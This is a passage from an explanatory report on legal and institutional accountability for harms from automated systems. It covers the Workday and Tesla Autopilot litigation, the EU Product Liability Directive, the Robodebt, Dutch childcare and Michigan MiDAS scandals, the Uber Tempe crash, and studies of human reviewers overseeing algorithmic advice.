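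Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most applicants for most jobs get rejection or silence. The useful comparison is of the rates at which the software screened out older and younger applicants. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and if so, nobody can calculate those rates from it. An accountability map that listed the evidence for each decision point would have exposed this gap before anyone sued.

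Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few would, because a single lost job rarely justifies the cost of having experts analyse the software.

### A driver, a carmaker and $243 million

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and drove through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour into a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

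Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that it should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system wasn't designed for and that it did too little to ensure drivers paid attention. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found both the driver and Tesla responsible. Reuters (2025) gives the main figures.

| Part of the verdict | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $129 million |
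| Driver's share (67 percent) | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's share (33 percent) | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total that Tesla owes | $242.6 million |

If the jury was right that the crash would not have happened without both an inattentive driver and a badly designed system, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. The jury had to make the shares add up to 100 percent, so it also judged how serious each fault was. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. Tesla owes only its own share of the compensatory damages, so the victims can't collect the other $86.4 million from it.

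The jury could award punitive damages only for gross negligence, which the judge defined as a conscious disregard of or indifference to people's lives, safety or rights. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) puts Tesla's value at the time at about $1 trillion, so the $200 million in punitive damages was roughly 0.02 percent of that.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla said no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also said such verdicts will discourage companies from adding safety features. That is a fair worry about driver assistance in general, but the plaintiffs' complaint was about missing limits on Autopilot. Cadillac had been selling a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching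 the road.

Tesla also argued that Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages awarded against the company itself. Three times $42.6 million is about $128 million, so accepting this argument would cut the punitive award by about $72 million. If the limit were three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the punitive award would be within it.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed and in November was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict, Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

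Even if the verdict survives, it may not help drivers who crash their own cars. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that in most states a driver who was 67 percent at fault would collect nothing.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court would divide liability for the same crash differently. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer whose defective product injures someone owes full compensation, even if another person's carelessness contributed. Tesla would therefore owe the victims the full amount and would have to recover what it could from McGee under national law. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the amount. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

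This liability is strict, so the victim has to prove only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it online, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Three of the rules matter especially for automated systems:

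- **Learning:** a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.
- **Updates:** a manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale, if it came from software under the manufacturer's control.
- **Inattention:** courts must consider foreseeable misuse, and the preamble to the European Union's directive gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration.

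The first rule settles who pays in many of the cases that fall into Matthias's responsibility gap. The manufacturer of his learning lift would have to compensate an injured passenger even though nobody could have predicted what the lift would do. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence for some products.

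Suppose the software in a hospital pump gives a patient ten times the right dose of a painkiller and causes permanent brain damage. He has no access to the code. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, in a form that he can understand. The court must then presume that the pump was defective if any of these conditions holds:

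1. The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
2. The pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a duty to keep logs.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient only needs to show that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. Companies now have a reason to keep better records, because missing evidence counts against them instead of the victim.

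Each member state must pass its own law to implement the directive. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October that software and AI should count as products too, but it will not report until late 2027 (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026).

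### Losses outside the directive

The directive would not help the van owner. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data, and according to its preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Mobley's claim would fail under it for the same reason.

The European Commission had proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made it easier to sue over AI under national fault rules by giving claimants access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so each country's law still governs such claims. The van owner's best route is probably the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for damage from unlawful handling of their data. A company that broke the rules must prove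 that it was in no way responsible for the damage. The GDPR helps her if the scoring company attached someone else's debts to her name, but not if it handled her data lawfully and the bank set its threshold too high.

Some American states have barred one defence without creating a new kind of claim. Since January 2026, California has not allowed defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system to argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Connecticut has barred employers since October from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Jordan Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. These laws prevent companies from repeating Air Canada's argument, but victims still have to prove their case.

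### Three rules, two victims

Who pays for harm depends heavily on the type of liability, as the refused loan and the pump overdose show. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrongful act.

| Rule | What the victim must show | Refused loan | Pump overdose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss | The scoring company pays if it skipped a basic check of its records | The manufacturer pays if it tested the pump carelessly |
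| Vicarious | An employee did wrong at work | The bank pays if the loan officer ignored an obvious error | The hospital pays if the nurse ignored an alarm |
| Strict | A defective product caused the harm | Nobody pays, because the directive excludes the loss | The manufacturer pays, however careful it was |

The fault rule protects the van owner less than the table suggests, because courts in many countries are reluctant to award purely financial losses between people who have no contract. Vicarious liability depends on a human wrong, so if the bank replaces the loan officer with software, no employee makes a mistake for which the bank would be liable. Rivers avoided this problem in *Moffatt* by treating the chatbot's answer as the airline's own statement and asking whether the airline had been careful.

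American courts sometimes define reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose the scoring company mixes up 25 records a year, each mistake costs someone €3,000, and a check costing €40,000 a year would prevent 20 of them. The check would prevent €60,000 of harm, so leaving it out is careless. A company that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would buy the check under either fault or strict liability. The victims of the remaining five mistakes would bear their own losses under fault liability but receive €15,000 in total under strict liability.

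But suppose only one victim in four files a claim. Leaving out the check would then add only €15,000 to the compensation the company pays, so skipping it would save the company money under either rule. Disclosure duties and group lawsuits such as Mobley's may therefore improve safety as much as the choice between fault and strict liability.

### Contracts that pass responsibility to the user

Suppliers often use contracts to pass responsibility to their customers. The scoring company's contract might state that the bank alone makes lending decisions, and limit the company's own liability to its annual fee of €60,000. Suppose the company mixes up the records of 400 applicants, who lose €1,500 each on average, and the bank compensates them all. The bank pays €600,000 and recovers €60,000, even though only the scoring company can correct its matching system.

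The van owner never agreed to that contract, so it doesn't limit what she can claim from either company. It still affects her indirectly by giving the supplier less reason to prevent the mistake. A contract can reasonably make the bank responsible for the threshold, which the bank chooses, but not for records the bank can't see.

Companies also pass responsibility to users, as when the terms of AI coding tools make the user responsible for checking the output. Warnings can have a similar effect. Tesla told drivers to stay attentive, and argued in court that McGee had neither read nor followed its warnings. The EU directive limits both methods. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. A manufacturer may still agree not to recover compensation from a small company whose software it uses. This leaves the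 victim no worse off, since the manufacturer has to pay anyway.

### What damages cannot repair

Florida's courts award compensatory damages to make injured people whole "to the extent that it is possible to measure" their injury in money, a phrase Tesla's motion quotes. That works reasonably well for the van owner, whose lost delivery contract had a price. Money can pay for Angulo's treatment but cannot restore his health, and his losses are harder to value. The jury put them at $70 million before reducing them for the driver's share. His lawyers had asked for $54 million, and Tesla argued for no more than $15 million. More evidence about his injuries would not settle which figure is right, because brain damage and chronic pain have no market price.

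Benavides receives nothing, and the money for her death goes to her family. Likewise, when families sue American health insurers over software that helped refuse care to a dying relative, any damages would go to the family, not the patient. Damages also come late. More than seven years after the crash, the courts have not settled how much Tesla must pay.

Besides money, the trial gave the families a chance to see Tesla defend its design in public before a jury that could hold it liable. A settlement would have paid them sooner but without that questioning. Tesla reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Punitive damages may also protect other people if they are large enough to change how a company designs its next product.

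The families of the children killed in Minab can't expect such a trial. The US law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat. The military can choose to pay the families of civilians it kills without admitting fault, and no court would examine why nobody noticed that the building was a school.

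## Public inquiries and a crash investigation

A court hearing a damages claim examines the dispute in front of it, while a public inquiry can go back to the memo in which someone first proposed the system and make officials explain what they knew.

Investigators have examined three benefit systems, in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, and the Uber crash in Arizona that killed Elaine Herzberg. The records show who commissioned each system, what warnings they received, how it was designed and run, what happened to complaints, and who was eventually held accountable.

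### How Robodebt invented debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's government ran from 2015 to 2019 to claim back welfare payments from people who had supposedly hidden earnings. Welfare payments depend on what someone earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software divided the year's earnings by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that the reported earnings were right, and if they couldn't, the agency demanded money.

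Suppose a student works full time for half a year, earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefits. For the other half she studies, truthfully reports no income, and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. In a simplified version of the rules, the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | While working | While studying |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
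| What the average implies | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Payment she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Payment due on her real earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Payment due on the average | None claimed | A$50 |
| False debt | A$0 | A$450 |

The false debt comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights of study, although she followed every rule. Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same all year, but many people on benefits have uneven earnings. An expert report for the later Royal Commission, summarised by its author on Austaxpolicy, singled out students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The scheme also went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone contacted in 2016 might need payslips more than five years old.

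According to Jones in *Fearful and forceless*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reports.

### The missing sentence in the Cabinet paper

Officials at the Department of Human Services, which ran welfare payments, proposed the scheme in late 2014. They expected about 867,000 checks and savings of roughly A$1 billion. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of welfare policy, advised that year that averaging might not be lawful.

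In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, later prime minister, received a briefing on the plan and authorised the two departments to develop it. The Royal Commission read this briefing as a warning that the plan needed new legislation. The paper that went to Cabinet's budget committee on 25 March said that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. Between the briefing and the paper, Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official, told Social Services staff that the revised plan would not use averaging. He had deleted the reference to it from the draft and added a statement that the way officials assessed income would not change.

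The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the deception did not fully explain the mistake. By the day of the meeting, at least two Social Services officials knew that the scheme would use averaging and had come to accept it. Compliance officers had long averaged people's income as a last resort, when they had looked for records from employers and other sources and found nothing better, and some staff honestly saw no difference in principle. But the software skipped that search and averaged whenever the person failed to provide evidence, so the last resort became the normal method. Nobody properly consulted the Human Services lawyers about the change.

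Many people won their cases at a tribunal, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A tribunal member could cancel an individual debt but could not shut down the software. In January 2017, after heavy press criticism, the department paused the scheme and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal position. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed. It ended after the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law.

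### Two inquiries, six people

The Royal Commission sat from August 2022 to July 2023. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Its report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted the passage on the day of the report's release in his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A sealed chapter referred six people to the new anti-corruption body, which at first decided to take no action. The body's inspector then found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A deputy commissioner took over and published the results in March 2026.

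| Person and role | Royal Commission, 2023 | National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Knew of the averaging and the legal advice, and let Cabinet go uninformed | Corrupt: intentionally misled Social Services officials |
| Serena Wilson, senior official, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
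| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly failed to advise that averaging was unlawful, then overstated the case for it | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading Cabinet, and stopped work that could have exposed the scheme | Not corrupt |
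| Scott Morrison, minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking an obvious question | Not corrupt |

The two bodies differ most clearly over Morrison. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why his department had dropped its view that the plan needed legislation. The later investigators said that the paper was one of 51 from his portfolio, that ministers relied on short summaries, and that the department heads' signatures served as a warranty. They said a minister can be responsible to Cabinet for his department's failures without being personally at fault.

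This follows the distinction between answering for a decision and deserving blame for it. It is probably fair to Morrison as a judgement about corruption, but it describes an alarming way to govern. The minister relied on the department heads, who relied on their staff, who had not properly involved the lawyers. The investigators recommend attaching an independent written legal opinion to any such proposal, so that each person in the chain would have legal advice to rely on.

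Another dispute is over who told the accounting firm PwC not to deliver the final report of its 2017 review for Human Services. The Royal Commission blamed Campbell. The later investigators thought it more likely that her deputy, Malisa Golightly, gave the instruction, and that she feared a leak. Golightly had died before either inquiry began, so she could not give her account.

### What it cost those responsible

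No one has faced criminal charges. The investigators decided not to refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because important admissions the two had made could not be used in a criminal court. Both have retired. Felicity de Somerville was not surprised. She told Michael West Media that the agency had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning (*‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026).

The public service's disciplinary inquiry found that twelve current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times. They included Campbell and Renee Leon, who succeeded her as head of Human Services, according to The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024). Leon had questioned in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had asked for a change in the law to make clear that such inquiries can cover former department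 heads, and to allow formal declarations against them.

Most of the consequences have been financial, and taxpayers have borne them. In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. Cash compensation, including legal costs, made up A$112 million of it, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. After an appeal, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily (2026), an average of A$3,800 each. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*), by which time some of the debts will be more than ten years old.

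### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who work can claim an allowance that covers much of the cost of childcare. In 2013, after news that a gang had used Bulgarian residents to defraud the benefits system, politicians demanded a tougher approach. The tax service, which pays the allowance, set up a team to pursue suspect childminding agencies and began using a risk model to choose which claims to check.

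The model gave each application a score and learned from earlier results. The applications with the highest scores went to officials for manual checks. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), found that having a nationality other than Dutch raised the score, and that the officials did not learn why the software had picked a family. They checked these applications with little to go on except the high score.

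A legal rule then caused most of the harm. The tax service held that a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs had no right to any allowance for that year. A mother who received €10,000 and could account for all but €200 of her own contribution had to repay the full €10,000. If the service labelled her as grossly negligent or fraudulent, she could also lose the right to a reasonable repayment plan. The rule applied even to parents whom the risk model had never flagged, so a fair model would have spread the hardship more evenly without preventing it.

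In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax service, advised that the service had acted wrongly towards a group of parents at one childminding agency and should compensate them. Her managers did not act on the advice. In August the National Ombudsman published a report on the same group, more than 200 families, and also recommended compensation. Parents who went to court had little success, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. It later apologised.

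In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and judges. The government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won that election, governed until 2024 and then became head of NATO. One junior finance minister had resigned in 2019. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, resigned as Labour leader, and Eric Wiebes, who had once supervised the tax service, left the cabinet. Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensation in 2024.

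Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax service. The data protection authority fined it €2.75 million in 2021 for its discriminatory use of nationality data and €3.7 million in 2022 for an illegal blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The state was paying itself, so the fines mattered mainly as public findings of wrongdoing. More than 40,000 parents have since been recognised as victims and are entitled to at least €30,000 each. A collective resignation affects every minister, but it does not establish what any one of them should have done differently.

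### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a $47 million system from private suppliers. It compared claimants' reports with employers' pay records. Like Robodebt, it spread earnings evenly over a longer period, in this case a quarter, and treated any mismatch with the claimant's reports as suspicious. Robodebt issued only demands for repayment, but MiDAS also issued accusations of fraud.

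The system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that she no longer checked. If she didn't reply within ten days, it could find her guilty. The penalty was up to four times the supposed overpayment, so someone wrongly accused of taking $1,000 could owe $5,000 plus interest. The state collected the money from wages and tax refunds. Claimants had a constitutional right to proper notice and a chance to reply before the state took their property, but many got neither.

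Legal aid lawyers noticed the flood of cases and sued in federal court in 2015. The agency stopped the fully automatic findings that summer and later agreed to re-examine the old ones, which produced unusually good evidence. Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018:

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases | Wrong on review |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85 percent |
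| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44 percent |

The two groups together included about 44,000 false accusations in less than two years. The error rate was about half as high in cases with human involvement, though the groups may also have differed in other ways, and 44 percent is still a terrible error rate for fraud accusations. Before launch, any manager could have asked staff to re-read 20 of the software's findings, and on average 17 would have been wrong.

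The agency's director moved to another job in 2017, and the state refunded about $21 million. People who also wanted damages first had to establish that they could sue the state. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could, and the state settled for $20 million that October, nine years after the launch.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's self-driving unit tested about 40 modified Volvos in Tempe, Arizona. The state had invited such tests in 2015 and did not require companies to apply to run them. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash.

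| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg, who is pushing a bicycle across the road, and classifies her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| About 6 to 1 seconds | The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 3.9 seconds | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now see Herzberg ahead |
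| 1.2 seconds | The system recognises that a crash is imminent but does not brake hard, because its designers left emergencies to the operator |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez begins to steer away |

The software could not assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It also discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it never predicted her path. Uber's engineers had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could not prevent a crash altogether. They had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with theirs. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations, and in the other three the car would have hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

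Uber had no dedicated safety manager. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes, but Uber cut this to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks Uber did make caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. Uber therefore knew that its last safeguard, the operator, was unreliable when it cut the crew to one. The news site The Information reported that December that a manager named Robbie Miller had emailed executives about poor safety practices five days before the crash.

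The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision and lack of measures against complacency contributed, as did Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

The criminal case had a narrower focus. The county prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the file to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney wrote a one-page letter finding "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). This removed the conflict of interest, so the file went back to the first office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023), and the Maricopa County Superior Court put her on probation for three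 years (*Sentencing Order*, 2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona programme (Meyer, 2019).

### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term in work she published in full as *Moral Crumple Zones* in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human may take the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot abruptly handed back control.

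The label fits only if blame concentrated on the operator and she had little real control. The first condition clearly holds in the criminal case, where Vasquez was the only person charged although the NTSB had traced contributing causes to the company and the state.

The second is harder to decide. Vasquez was trained, rested and familiar with the route, and she could see the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough. Vasquez had chosen to put on a television show. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and earlier in the drive she had looked away for 26 seconds at a stretch. The pilots in Elish's example, by contrast, had to make sense of a sudden failure in the dark.

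But the NTSB also states that people are very poor at watching automation for rare failures, and that they watch less closely the better the system works. Vasquez had driven the loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that investigators who accept this research should not name the operator as the cause and the company as a contributor. The objection is fair for drifting attention. It is weaker for Vasquez's deliberate breach of a rule she knew, since most people would blame a bored lifeguard who watched a film on duty.

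Vasquez fits Elish's idea only in part. She had control over her phone, and some punishment for using it was reasonable. She had no control over the disabled brakes, the empty passenger seat or the unwatched recordings, and fixing any one of these might have saved Herzberg whatever Vasquez did. The outcome looks unjust mainly because nobody else had to answer in a criminal court.

The three benefit systems had no operator in Vasquez's position, because automation had removed the officials who used to check each case or left them little to do. Claimants bore the consequences of the failures instead. In Michigan, the state also blamed them, recording them as frauds based on its own faulty calculations.

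### What an inquiry can find out

Inquiries are good at obtaining documents because they have the power to demand them. Without that power, nobody outside the organisations involved would know that Withnell had deleted a reference to averaging, or that Uber had caught 18 operators with their phones. Damages claims can also expose documents, but many claims settle before trial, so the public may never see them.

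Motives are harder to establish. The two Australian inquiries worked from largely the same papers but disagreed about four of the six people. This was partly because the second inquiry applied a legal definition of corruption and the first did not, and partly because they drew different inferences about what busy people noticed, which documents alone cannot completely settle.

Getting an explanation can also make it harder to punish people. Withnell and Wilson had to answer questions, and in return prosecutors can't use important parts of what they said. American law similarly keeps NTSB reports out of civil damages cases, and the board does not assign blame. These rules encourage people to talk, which helps prevent the next disaster. But they also mean that the body that gets the best explanation often can't impose a penalty. A court can, but it may consider only one person's conduct, as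 it did when sentencing Vasquez.

The four cases show how a failure can get through every stage of approval, but not how often that happens. Governments set up inquiries after disasters, and investigators looking back nearly always find an ignored memo. Nobody investigates the projects that officials dropped because of such a memo, or those that went ahead despite one and worked well. Michigan's review came closer to measuring a failure rate, because the agency rechecked its old decisions in bulk instead of waiting for complaints. But its error rate is for one system, not for automated fraud detection in general.

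### When the harm could still be undone

Herzberg's death was immediately irreversible. The harm in the benefit cases could be undone at first, because an agency can quickly cancel a debt notice, but it became permanent as people lived with the demands. Mothers told the Royal Commission that their children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In the Netherlands, the authorities placed more than 1,600 children of affected parents in care. The national statistics office found little sign that the scandal had made this more likely than for similar families, so it may not have caused every placement. But the €30,000 payment could not restore the homes or marriages that parents had lost.

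In every case somebody could have prevented later harm at modest cost.

| When | Who could have acted | What it would have taken |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, March 2015 | The heads of the two departments | Attaching the 2014 legal advice to the Cabinet paper |
| Robodebt, early 2017 | Wilson | Giving the Ombudsman a truthful account while the scheme was paused |
| Netherlands, March 2017 | The managers of the benefits office | Following Palmen's advice and looking for similar cases |
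| Michigan, before October 2013 | The agency's director | Checking a small sample of fraud findings by hand |
| Tempe, autumn 2017 | Uber's head of operations | Keeping the second operator, or reviewing the recordings |

Most of these steps lacked a check by someone who did not need the project to succeed, and none required a better algorithm. The 2017 pause was probably Australia's best chance, because the software was already off and an outside forum was asking the right question, but the scheme then ran for more than two further years.

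The benefit cases also show a weakness in reserving only irreversible decisions for people. Officials would have considered a debt notice reversible, so the decision would have stayed with the software. A rule about what happens after the notice would have worked better. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency should normally not start or continue collecting a debt while the person disputes it. That keeps the decision reversible during the dispute. It doesn't protect people who are too ill or frightened to object, or who never open the letter. For them, an official would have to check the debt before the agency sends the demand.

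## Experiments and field records on human reviewers

An official who checks a debt before the demand goes out protects people only if she notices the debts that are wrong. Such checks can fail badly. In Michigan's review, 44 percent of the fraud findings that people had some part in were mistaken. To learn what reviewers add, researchers have run experiments that give a machine's advice to some people and not to others. Journalists, auditors and officials have also reported how often staff change what software recommends.

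### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies on human overseers to limit discrimination by high-risk systems. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether they do in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much to pay back to someone who had lent them money for an investment. The researchers then trained programs to predict which applicants would do well at each task. The "generic" programs used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The "fair" programs did not use either.

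In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. About a third worked alone, a third got advice from a fair program, and a third got advice from a generic one. The researchers warned users of the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Everyone's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

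The professionals picked the program's recommended option only about 55 percent of the time, even when it had a clearly higher overall grade. Choosing at random would have given 50 percent. They followed the generic program as readily as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. Most would have earned more by always following either program.

The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals working without a program tended to favour women. With the fair program that tendency disappeared, and with the generic program they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair program did not remove bias by nationality. The professionals rejected nearly half of the recommendations, but this is weak evidence of careful oversight because they were partly acting on their own preferences, including one for applicants of their own nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarises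 the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

The task was artificial in one important way. The professionals saw only a few graded characteristics and could not open a file or phone anyone, so they could not find facts the program lacked. A loan officer who can compare the van owner's bank statements with her credit record might find one. In later interviews, participants said they thought they could judge individual circumstances better than the software. They also asked for guidance on when to override it and for feedback on whether their decisions were right.

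### Bail decisions with and without a score

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judicial officer decides whether the defendant can go home without paying or must deposit cash bail. Dozens of places use the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that he will miss court or commit a new crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

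In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers showed the court the PSA risk assessment in a random half of hearings between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45 percent were released without bail when the court saw the score and 58 percent when it didn't. Across all scores, 28 percent of defendants committed new crimes when the court had seen the assessment and 27 percent when it hadn't, a difference that chance can explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change.

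Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, both as best guesses. The score was poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones, and bail itself changed the behaviour of only about 5 percent of defendants. If bail rarely prevents crime, even a perfect reviewer could not have reduced crime much by deciding who should pay it.

It is hard to tell from such records how often a judge is right. A judge can err by releasing someone who then offends, or by demanding bail from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can see the second kind of error, because nobody knows what the defendant would have done if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used the random assignment to get around this problem.

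To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 defendants are randomly assigned to each group. Without the score, judges release 700 people, of whom 150 offend and 550 don't. With the score, they release 650, of whom 120 offend and 530 don't. Because assignment is random, each group should contain about the same number of people who wouldn't offend if released. Judges with the score release 20 fewer of these people, so they must demand needless bail from about 20 more. They also make 30 fewer mistaken releases, so on balance they make about 10 fewer errors, although the total number of errors in either group remains unknown.

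In the real data on 1,891 first arrests, the score did not significantly change the judges' errors. Following the score alone would have led to more needless bail than the judges imposed. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judges, but the model dates from 2024 or earlier, so that result is weak evidence about current models.

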